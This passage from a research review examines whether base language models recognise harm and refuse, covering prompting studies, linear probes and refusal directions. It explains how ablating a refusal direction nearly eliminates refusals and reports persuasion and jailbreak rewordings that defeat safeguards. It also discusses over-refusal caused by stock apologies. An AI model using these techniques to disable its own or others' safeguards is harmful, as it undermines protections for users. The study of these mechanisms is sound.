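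Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got strong results with a much shorter prompt. Their method, URIAL, starts every request with the same 1,011-token prompt, which contains a paragraph of instructions and three example exchanges in the style of a polished assistant. They tested safety on 200 requests designed to draw out harmful answers, and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5.

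The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with a simple template and 4.29 with URIAL. With eight examples it scored 4.97, nearly matching the official chat version's 5.00. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.92 with three examples, higher than its fine-tuned version's 4.75. For Llama 2 70B, URIAL raised the score from 1.50 to 4.96.

These figures are weaker evidence for elicitation than they appear, because the prompt gives the model a safety policy and a sample refusal to imitate before any test request. Its instructions prohibit harmful, unethical and illegal content and allow the assistant to decline. In one of its three examples, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines, explains that violence is no solution and suggests reporting the theft.

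A shorter version of the prompt is more informative because it kept the instructions but only one example, a harmless question about renewable energy. Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88. The instructions stated the rule, but the model had to infer which requests the rule covered and how to refuse them.

By contrast, ordinary question-and-answer pairs with no special instructions had very little effect. They brought Llama 2 7B only to 1.97, or 2.17 when the examples were chosen to resemble each request. This seems to conflict with the 2021 result, in which 14 long conversations without refusals were enough. A plausible explanation is that those conversations reveal much more about the character giving the answers than a few plain answers do, but this is only a guess, because the models and tests also differed.

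### The words that tuning changes

Lin and colleagues also asked how different a tuned model's answers really are from what its base model would have written. They let the tuned model answer a request, then went through the answer one token at a time. At each position they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and noted where the tuned model's actual choice came in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens:

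$$\eta_t=\text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid q,o_1,\ldots,o_{t-1})$$

Here, q is the request and o_t is the token at position t. A rank of 1 means the base model would have chosen the same token.

Over 1,000 requests, the base Llama 2 7B model's first choice matched 77.7% of the tokens in the chat version's answers, and its top three choices included 92.2%. Across the three pairs of 7B models compared, about 5 to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. The differences were concentrated near the start of answers and became less common later. The team concluded that tuning mostly teaches an assistant's style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

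This is persuasive for knowledge. In one example, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first at the point where the tuned model gave it as the answer. For refusal, the same data suggest the opposite, because the tokens that changed most often included "sorry", "cannot", "However" and "Instead", which turn an answer into a refusal. Even a small share of changed tokens can include the ones that matter. If the tuned model begins its reply to the sick-note request with "I cannot" and the base model would have begun with "Dear", the two replies differ completely, even if the base model, given the words "I cannot", would also rank every later word of the refusal first.

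The base model agrees with the tuned model partly because each comparison gives it the tuned model's earlier words, including the opening of the response. A base model is much more likely to continue an apology than to start one. The averages also come mostly from harmless requests, which made up 800 of the 1,000. The high rate of agreement is therefore good evidence that base models can continue a refusal, but weak evidence that they would start one.

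### Which part of the prompt does the work

URIAL combines a layout, instructions and examples, so its success doesn't show which of them the model needs. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed different combinations of the three from prompts for three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4o then rated the safety of the models' answers to 100 harmful requests, again from 1 to 5.

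| What came with the request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Layout only | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Layout and instructions | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Examples only | 4.17 | 4.70 | 4.99 |
| Layout and examples | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| All three | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

The examples made the most difference, followed by the instructions. Adding a layout made all three models less safe (top two rows). Without a layout, a base model often failed to treat the text as a request, and its rambling did little harm. The layout helped it answer, often harmfully. So in some tests, base models appear safe partly because they fail to engage with the request.

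These results don't show that the harmless examples matter, because the set always included the refusal about torture. Small gaps between rows are also weak evidence of a real difference. Llama 2 7B with the full three-example prompt scored 4.97 here but 4.29 in the original URIAL tests, which used a different judge and twice as many harmful requests.

Leaving out the questions reduces the information in the examples. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which the prompt contained only the assistant's answers from a URIAL prompt, one of them a refusal. Base models still handled both harmless and unsafe requests effectively. Such a prompt includes a refusal without the request that led to it, so the model has to supply most of the connection between the two itself. However, a refusal usually indicates what is being refused.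 The one in the three-example URIAL prompt mentions violence and reporting crimes to the authorities, which is a strong hint about the missing question.

The same paper reports a training version of the experiment. Gemma 2 9B, trained on answers without the requests, refused many more unsafe requests when those answers included refusals. Its refusal rate approached that of a model trained on matched requests and refusals, although it needed more data. Matched pairs therefore help, but the model can apparently infer much of the matching without them.

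Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock sentence in a typical refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", from the reason, such as that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties. They prompted the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with examples that contained the sentence alone, the reason alone or both. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a good photo.

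All three kinds of example kept compliance with harmful requests to 6% or less, but they differed in their effect on harmless requests. With reasons alone, Llama answered 81% of the harmless requests on one test and 84% on another. With both the stock sentence and the reason, it answered only 52% and 65%, and its rates were about as low with the stock sentence alone. Mistral showed the same pattern at somewhat lower rates.

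So either part can produce refusals, but the stock sentence makes the model refuse too often. The weights were identical in every condition, so the model could evidently tell many of the harmless requests from harmful ones, but it acted on that difference less when given the apologetic examples. This is evidence that base models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than their refusals suggest. However, a reason, unlike an apology, also indicates what to look for, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test what the models could recognize beforehand. Both models also date from 2024, so their pretraining text could have contained many assistant refusals.

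The result held in fine-tuning. After training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, Llama trained on full refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while Llama trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of the training answers to the end also reduced mistaken refusals. A neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", led to more mistaken refusals than reasons alone but fewer than an apology. The repeated opening itself seems to make the model more likely to react to surface features of a request.

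### Harder requests, longer conversations and pressure

The high scores for prompted base models come mainly from single, fairly direct requests, which are a lenient test. Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, some of them persuasive. A fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and an average of 82.8% in the persuasive styles. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 23.2% to 47.9%. All of these models had been through safety training or at least instruction training, so the figures are only indirect evidence about prompted base models. But they show that a model can score well on direct requests and very poorly on persuasive ones, and there is no obvious reason why a thousand tokens of examples would protect against persuasion better than training did.

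Long conversations are a particular worry because the examples make up a smaller share of the context as the user adds to it. Huang and colleagues tested general answer quality in two-turn conversations, with a judge scoring the answers out of ten. Llama 2 7B with URIAL fell from 4.39 on the first turn to 2.31 on the second, while the official chat version fell from 6.54 to 4.88. The 70B model scored higher with URIAL, at 6.34 and then 4.34, but its score still fell by more than its chat version's. The test did not measure refusals. A model that fails to follow the conversation might give answers too incoherent to be harmful, or might stop applying the rule it received at the start.

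Prompted models were also worse than chat models at following precise instructions. On a test with instructions that a program can check, the 70B model with URIAL averaged 31.1%, against 45.5% for the chat version, and even the 7B chat model reached 41.5%. Prompting may therefore not be enough for the policy part of safety behavior, such as applying a developer's rules about forged notes and school plays, which requires attention to exact conditions. It may still be enough to make a model decline to help with torture, which takes only a rough sense of what is harmful.

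User pressure is a further difficulty because a base model treats both the developer's examples and the user's messages as earlier text that is evidence about who is speaking next. A user who writes at length as though the assistant had already agreed to help gives the model evidence for a different character from the one in the developer's examples. Safety training can teach a model to give less weight to the user's claims about the assistant, but the persuasion results suggest that it may not do so reliably.

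### What a few examples can prove

When a base model refuses after reading a few examples, its weights already contain nearly everything the behavior needs. The information the prompt adds can be estimated with a measure of task complexity proposed by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which treats a prompt as a short program. The one-example URIAL prompt has 543 tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 15 bits, and the whole prompt comes to roughly 8,100 bits, or one kilobyte. By this measure, only about a kilobyte of added information was enough for Llama 2 70B to reach a safety score of 4.88 on URIAL's direct requests.

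If a few examples are enough to produce a behavior in a base model, that does not show the behavior was already there. Given three examples of an assistant politely declining gardening questions, a capable base model might well decline further ones, but nobody would conclude that pretraining had given it a latent tendency to refuse them.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Kim and Kim added a stock refusal only to training answers for requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 safety examples. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while models trained with one of the other chosen words stayed at 88% or above. A few dozen examples had strengthened a useless link between a word and refusal. So when examples quickly produce sensible refusals, the speed doesn't by itself show that the model already linked harmful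 requests to refusal before it saw them.

A prompt is a stronger test when it leaves more of the behavior unstated. URIAL's full prompt leaves little unstated, since it gives both the rule and a demonstration. With unpaired answers, the model has to work out which requests to refuse. Askell and colleagues' conversations contain no refusals, and a bare request to LLaMA 1 supplies hardly more than the label of an assistant. Refusals appeared in all of these settings, though less consistently when the prompt gave less help. In the last two, they can't have come from ChatGPT.

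The evidence therefore counts against a strict version of the added-control view, in which a base model has no working connection between harm and refusal. It fits the persona account better, because the connection becomes stronger when the context describes a scrupulous helper. But the evidence covers only what base models write, and a trained model may produce similar refusals through a different mechanism. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna both refused, in noticeably different styles, and we can't tell from their answers alone whether Vicuna's training strengthened the base model's tendency to refuse or replaced it.

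## What probes find inside base models

A base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally even when its answers don't show it. Using linear probes, researchers have found what looks like this distinction in base models from several developers. They have had more trouble showing that the probes detect harm rather than something that accompanies it.

### How a linear probe works

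To train a probe, researchers run labeled requests through a model and save its activations, usually those of one layer at the last token, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe then computes a score for each request:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and b until harmful requests tend to get positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

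As an invented example, suppose a layer produces only two activations per request, and training gives the probe weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If the forged sick note has activations of 1.5 and 0.2, its score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.8, and the probe labels it harmful. If the honest email has activations of 0.3 and 0.8, its score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.2, and the probe labels it harmless.

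A real layer has thousands of activations, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred training requests. The probe therefore has to be tested on held-out requests, which it did not train on. Suppose it gives two held-out harmful requests scores of 1.1 and −0.2, and two harmless ones 0.3 and −0.9. With a cutoff at zero, it classifies half of them correctly. But if we pair each harmful request with each harmless one, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs. This share, 0.75, is the AUROC (often just AUC), for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it is useful when a probe ranks new requests well but its cutoff is in the wrong place.

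A probe's high score on held-out requests shows that some signal in the activations correlates with the label, and that a weighted sum can extract it for new requests of the same kind. The score doesn't show that the signal represents harm, or that the model uses it. A base model's activations separate requests in many ways, such as by language, length or politeness, and the researcher's labels determine which of these the probe is trained to detect.

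### From moral verbs to harmful requests

Researchers were looking for this kind of structure before chat assistants existed. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What is Right*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They turned good, neutral and bad verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and computed the direction along which the model's representations of these questions varied most. A phrase's position along this "moral direction" correlated with people's yes-or-no judgments, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people online.

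The direction's scores depended partly on context. "Killing people" scored −1.0, while "killing time" scored 0.4. In a separate set of 966 pairs of statements, the direction identified the more acceptable one 84% of the time. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, while the online participants gave it an average of 0.8. The choice of verbs used to compute the direction also mattered, since directions computed from random verbs correlated at most moderately with human judgments.

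This result is about the morality of actions, not the harmfulness of requests. Poisoning someone is wrong, for example, but a novelist's question about how detectives catch poisoners is harmless. The experiment also used SBERT, a version of BERT further trained to compare sentences, so the direction may not come from the original pretraining alone, though it did appear without any safety training.

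Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained two simple classifiers at every layer of base and chat models to separate malicious prompts from normal ones. One classifier was linear and the other was a small neural network. The models came from five families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near 80% after the first layer and above 95% a few layers later, and was about the same for base and chat models. The researchers concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining rather than in alignment.

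That conclusion goes further than the evidence. After a single layer, the last token's activations have combined information from the other words only once, so they probably reflect which words are present more than what the request means. The team did check that the classifiers performed near chance before the first layer, when the last token carries no information about the rest of the prompt. This shows that the classifiers detected a real difference between the prompts, but not whether it was a difference in wording or meaning.

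*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers computed an average difference in activations from about 200 short scenarios, then checked whether the resulting direction also separated Reddit posts that people had labeled with that concern.

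The separation appeared in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, but the paper's lower bound on AUC is only 0.55, so some of the separations may be barely better than guessing. The team also reported each separation at the layer where it was largest, which inflates the figures. But moving from written scenarios to Reddit posts is a much bigger change than Zhou and colleagues' classifiers faced, so a weaker result is unsurprising.

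Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on this structure. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened all five separations in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues describe this as selective rewiring of structure formed in pretraining. That reading seems fair, because if post-training had created the structure, it would be hard to explain why some tuned models have less of it than their base versions.

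### When the signals appear during pretraining

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and researchers can probe these to see when a distinction becomes detectable. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model, training a separate probe for each of the model's 32 layers at each checkpoint. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

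None of their five tests used harmful requests. The closest tested whether a statement about a minority group was toxic. The others covered truthfulness, privacy, stereotypes and "robustness". In the robustness test, the probe only had to detect sentences in which the team had randomly changed the case of some letters. A model could encode that difference without representing anything we would call trustworthiness.

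The newest probe results across training checkpoints measure how well probes distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) probed Olmo 3 with pairs of statements that differed only in one fact, such as which branch of the military a person served in. For the 7-billion-parameter model, probe error (one minus the AUROC) was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, less than 1% of the way through the main stage of pretraining. It fell to 0.151 by the end of that stage and to 0.105 after midtraining, and was 0.111 in the released base model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 at an early checkpoint to 0.072 in the released base model.

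Truth kept getting easier for probes to detect throughout pretraining, whereas Amber's probes leveled off early. This may be because a model can recognize an obscure fact only if it has learned that fact, and it keeps learning facts as it trains. Recognizing that a request for a forged document is suspicious may require much less knowledge. The truth curves are therefore a poor guide to when harm recognition forms, and Wu and Wei did not probe the checkpoints for harm.

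### What else a probe could be detecting

Zhou and colleagues took their malicious prompts from three public collections and had GPT-4 and Claude write the normal ones. The two groups therefore differed in author, and probably in topic and phrasing, so a classifier could have used any of these differences to tell them apart. Most early probe studies of harm have this problem.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the test data. They trained probes on instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98%. But a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that had scored 99.5% flagged only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two widely used test sets it had not been trained on. One probe on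 Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests. On the original datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

The team next had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions for two of the datasets, the probes labeled 83% to 100% correctly, so the original wording had evidently caused the errors. Dangerous-sounding words also caused errors. The probes labeled as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

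These experiments show what the probes learned from those training sets, which is not the same as what the models represent. If every harmful training example is a blunt how-to question and every harmless one is an ordinary chore, a probe can separate them by phrasing alone, and nothing in training pushes it toward a subtler signal of harm. HarmBench and AdvBench also contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests the probe flagged. A probe could rank harmful requests above harmless ones quite well and still miss most of the harmful ones because its cutoff was wrong for the new data.

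Results are less bleak with more varied training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmful requests, disguised requests, hidden instructions and ordinary prompts. Fomin trained each probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.912 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using the model's internal features, so a probe could easily have used differences between datasets as a shortcut.

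Still, 0.912 is far above chance, so a good part of the signal carried over to unfamiliar datasets. It carried over poorly to HarmBench, where accuracy was 43% with the standard setup and 65% when the probe used a different token. Fomin mixed several kinds of attack, and the main model was instruction-tuned, as were all of Wang and colleagues' models. Neither study directly measures harm recognition in base models, but the same dataset weaknesses would affect a probe of any model.

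### Harm in nearly identical requests

The best evidence on harm in base models comes from another part of Wu and Wei's study. They first confirmed the problem with public safety datasets by showing that a classifier using only the words reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 where they could run the check. They then built their own dataset from minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the part that determines the label.

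Claude rewrote requests from 31 public collections as a real person might type them, and wrote a harmless version of each. One harmful request asks how people get cash out of an account they do not own, and its harmless version asks about an account they jointly own. There are more than 520,000 pairs, and the median pair differs by seven words. Because Claude wrote both requests in each pair on nearly the same subject, the probe can't tell them apart by author or source collection, and topic and phrasing help much less than usual.

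Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on one side and edited many of the pairs to restore the balance, but some verbal clues remained. There were about 7,400 more pairs with "never" only in the harmful version than pairs with it only in the harmless version.

They probed the base versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, using a larger probe than the one described above. The larger probe computes a weighted sum across all layers at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. The table shows how many labeled examples this probe needed to reach two levels of AUROC on new pairs.

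| Qwen2.5 base model | Labels needed for 0.90 | Labels needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 560,000 | Not reached with a million |
| 1.5B | 7,100 | Not reached with a million |
| 3B | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 7B | 920 | 19,000 |
| 14B | 460 | 5,500 |
| 32B | 350 | 2,300 |
| 72B | 120 | 790 |

With a million labels, the remaining error followed a simple law:

$$E(N) = 0.054\,N^{-0.412}$$

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling of size reduces the error by about a quarter. The law gives an AUROC of about 0.98 for the 7B model and 0.99 for the 72B model. Error on these pairs also fell with size in the four other model families tested, including Olmo 3.

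The small label counts in the table are more informative than the near-perfect scores. A probe trained on a million labels might learn thousands of slightly suspicious words one by one, but 120 labels are too few for that. The probe for the 72B model also needed far fewer examples than the one for the 0.5B model, even though it had about 30 times as many weights to fit. The most likely explanation is that larger base models already represent something close to harmfulness in an easily accessible form.

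Harder versions of the task required many more labels. When Wu and Wei placed the requests inside text designed to get past safeguards, or encoded them, the 72B model needed 20,000 labels to reach 0.90, and the 7B model did not reach it with a million. Another test kept the content the same and changed only the rule, and the probe had to tell whether the content broke that rule. The 72B model needed 88,000 labels to reach 0.90 on this test. Noisier labels probably explain some of the difficulty, but it makes sense that a base model would represent forgery as shady more clearly than it represents which clause of a company's policy a forged note violates.

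### Which controls answer which objection

No single control deals with every objection. Holding out whole datasets tests whether a probe depends on the quirks of a particular source, but phrasing that many harmful datasets share can still raise its score. Minimal pairs mostly remove differences in topic and phrasing, but Wu and Wei tested on pairs produced by the same process as the training pairs, so their scores don't show how well the probes would work on requests written by others.

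A probe trained on enough labels may also learn the distinction from the labels instead of finding it in the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which researchers give words random labels and test how well the probe learns them. Wu and Wei did not run a control task, but their results with few labels partly address this concern.

| Objection | Control that addresses it | Evidence on harm so far |
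|---|---|---|
| The probe recognizes the dataset | Test on a dataset absent from training | Fomin: AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912 in an instruction-tuned model |
| The probe depends on topic or phrasing | Minimal pairs, or harmless rewrites with the same structure | Wu and Wei: high AUROC in base models; Wang and colleagues: probes trained on ordinary datasets fail |
| The words alone give the label away | A classifier that sees only the words | Wang and colleagues, and Wu and Wei: it does well on public datasets |
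| The probe learns the distinction itself | Control tasks, or very few labels | Wu and Wei: 120 labels are enough for 0.90 in the largest base model |
| The model doesn't use the information | Change the activations and observe the answers | Not tested by these probe studies for refusal in base models |

### Readable information and its use

The last objection, that the model may not use what a probe can read, matters most for the link between harm and refusal. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for this objection by converting middle-layer activations into the words they most favored. In chat models, malicious prompts led to words with negative emotional associations and normal prompts to words with positive ones. Later layers turned these into the openings of refusals and answers, respectively. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, both kinds of prompt led to neutral words such as "answer".

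This fits the added-control view, in which safety training creates the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. But the team gave the base model bare requests that ended with a line break. Llama 2 base models do decline harmful requests after a suitable prompt, so the connection might have appeared if the context had described an assistant.

There is evidence that base models can use what probes find about morality. Yu and colleagues added their moral directions to the models' activations, a technique called steering, and gave the models a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Steering changed the base models' answers too, though the size of the effect varied. The effect was larger in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B than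 in their base versions, but smaller in the instruction-tuned Qwen models than in their base versions.

Qian and colleagues took a direction for truthfulness from Amber halfway through pretraining and added it to the finished chat model's activations. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68, slightly more than with a direction from the chat model itself. Fine-tuning had apparently changed that part of the model's structure little. These experiments show that intervening on such directions can influence a model's answers, but not that the model relies on them without intervention. None of the experiments tests refusal of harmful requests.

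### How much comes before safety training

For direct requests, most harm recognition seems to be in place before safety training. An AUROC of 0.98 in a 7B base model leaves little for later training to add on that test. Recognition has more room to improve on disguised requests and the details of a company's policy. How much safety training improves it there is uncertain, because Wu and Wei compared base and post-trained models only on truth. In that comparison, post-training reduced probe error by about 14% in both sizes of Olmo 3, and the gain was already present after supervised fine-tuning. If harm recognition behaves similarly, post-training sharpens it somewhat but doesn't create it.

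It is less certain that this recognition comes from ordinary human writing. The Qwen2.5 base models may have learned to recognize harm partly from assistants' refusals, since earlier Qwen models were pretrained partly on instruction data. Llama 2's pretraining text ends before ChatGPT's release, but the evidence that Llama 2 recognizes harm comes from prompts that a classifier could have separated by style. Probing a model as old as Llama 2 with Wu and Wei's minimal pairs would help settle this.

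## Moving refusal directions between base and trained models

Probes don't show whether a base model's recognition of harm is related to refusal, so researchers have also changed models' activations directly. Most of this work uses the refusal direction, a single direction in the activations that strongly affects whether chat models refuse. The results seem to conflict. Some experiments suggest that this direction comes from pretraining, and others suggest that safety training creates it.

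### Computing and using a refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model and save the activations at one layer and one token, usually just before the answer begins. They then average each group and subtract:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 6) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference, r, is (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

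Steering adds this direction to a model's activations. If the request for the honest email to the manager produces activations of (2, 1), steering moves them to (5, 5), near the average for harmful requests. If the model then refuses to write the email, this shows that the direction can cause refusal.

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

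Here x is the activation and r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, or (0.6, 0.8). If the request for a forged sick note has activations of (5, 5), its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. After ablation, every request scores zero on this direction, so the model can't use it to tell requests apart. If the model then stops refusing the sick note request, its refusal depended on the direction.

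Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). In a layer with thousands of activations, unrelated directions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, so a value that looks small may still be well above chance.

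The term "refusal direction" can mislead, because the direction is calculated by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, regardless of which ones the model refused. This hardly matters in a chat model that refuses almost every harmful request, but in a base model that refuses only some of them, the direction may mostly represent harmfulness or some other difference between the two sets.

### One direction in 13 chat models

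Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions for 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction. For each model, they chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing other behavior little. Ablating this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the refusal rate from 95% to 1% and the share of answers judged safe from 97% to 15%. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

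Ablation barely changed most models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, although all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, including conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Llama 3 8B could also still write its usual refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat it, so ablation had disrupted the decision to refuse but not the ability to produce the wording.

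A single direction did not account for all refusal in every model. With its refusal direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in one test, but to only 22.6% when the prompt included the model's default safety instructions. Written instructions could apparently still make this model refuse through some other mechanism. The same instructions made little difference to the Qwen models.

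Arditi and colleagues then tested whether the refusal direction existed before safety training. They ran harmful and harmless requests through four base models and measured how closely the activations lined up with the direction from each corresponding chat model. The activations lined up well for harmful requests and poorly for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the direction already exists in base models and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

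The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second. The team only measured the base models' activations and did not change them, so the result doesn't show that a base model uses the direction for anything. They also acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger". If it does, they may have used a different method to find the same harm recognition that probes find in base models.

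### From chat models into base models

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane and colleagues computed refusal directions from both the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and applied both to the base versions. Adding either direction raised refusals of harmful requests from about half to more than 88%, and it also made the models refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablation removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. They concluded that these two base models already refuse by the same mechanism as their chat versions, and that fine-tuning strengthens it.

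The results for LLaMA 1 were more mixed. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals, but the base model's own direction often led to what the team calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, the chat version, ablation worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with LLaMA's, so fine-tuning seems to have given Vicuna a different refusal mechanism from LLaMA's.

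Steering is a weaker test than ablation. Kissane and colleagues multiplied the added direction by an adjustable factor, so some of the base models may have refused only when the direction was stronger than any real request would make it. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a base model uses this direction to refuse when someone asks it to forge a sick note. Ablation does test this, and it succeeded only in the two models whose pretraining text may have included chatbot refusals.

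### From base models into trained models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the opposite transfer. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct model and a Tulu 3 model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The table shows refusal rates, with refusals identified by the opening words of the answers.

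| Requests and intervention | Base | Tulu 3 SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction ablated | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, Tulu direction ablated | – | – | 36% |
| Harmful, base direction ablated | – | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, Tulu direction added | – | – | 98% |
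| Harmless, base direction added | – | 85% | 8% |

In the Instruct model, ablating its own refusal direction almost eliminated refusals, while ablating the base model's direction had almost no effect. The two directions also had a very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

They ran the same kind of comparison on truthfulness, and the result makes this conclusion more convincing because it shows that the method can detect a direction that survives post-training. They computed a truthfulness direction from true and false statements and used it to try to flip a model's judgment of whether a statement was true. On statements about which country a city is in, the base model's direction moved the Instruct model's answers 90% of the way to a complete flip, compared with 88% for the Instruct model's own direction.

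But ablating the base model's refusal direction lowered the base model's own refusal rate only from 21% to 17%, so we would hardly expect that direction to control another model's refusals. The directions for the base and Instruct models also came from different token positions, which could have made them less similar. The failed ablation in the Tulu model is weak evidence, since the model still refused 79% of harmful requests when its own direction was ablated.

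The Gemma 2 9B comparison avoids the problem with token positions because the base and chat directions came from the same layer and position. Ablating the base direction lowered the chat model's refusals only from 98% to 87%, whereas ablating the chat direction eliminated them. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, however, ablating the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by ablating the chat direction. That looks to me like substantial transfer, although Du and colleagues count Qwen as another case of poor transfer. Their description is fair for steering, where the base direction made the chat model refuse 27% of harmless requests and the chat direction made it refuse 68%.

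A refusal direction from the Tulu model also controlled much of the refusal in Meta's Instruct model. Du and colleagues describe Tulu as an intermediate stage, but two organizations trained Tulu and Instruct separately from the same base model. The direction may have transferred because both kinds of training built on something in the base model that the base direction failed to capture, or because similar refusals in the two sets of training data led to similar mechanisms.

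### Why a single direction can be enough

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) looked for a refusal direction in successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, and tested whether ablating it reduced refusals. Ablation had a negligible effect in the base model. It reduced refusals after supervised fine-tuning and had a larger effect after preference training and reinforcement learning. The direction after supervised fine-tuning was already closely aligned with the final checkpoint's direction.

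This result shows that a working refusal direction existed by the end of supervised fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the base model had nothing similar, because the base model rarely refused and ablation can only remove refusals that would otherwise occur. Adding the final model's direction to the base model would have been a better test. Labunets does not attribute the larger effect in later checkpoints to any one stage, because the checkpoints also differ in training data and objectives.

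The paper also offers an explanation of why refusal depends on so few directions. When a model trains on a refusal, the error on the first token of the answer produces a gradient on the last layer's activations:

$$g=W(p-e_t)$$

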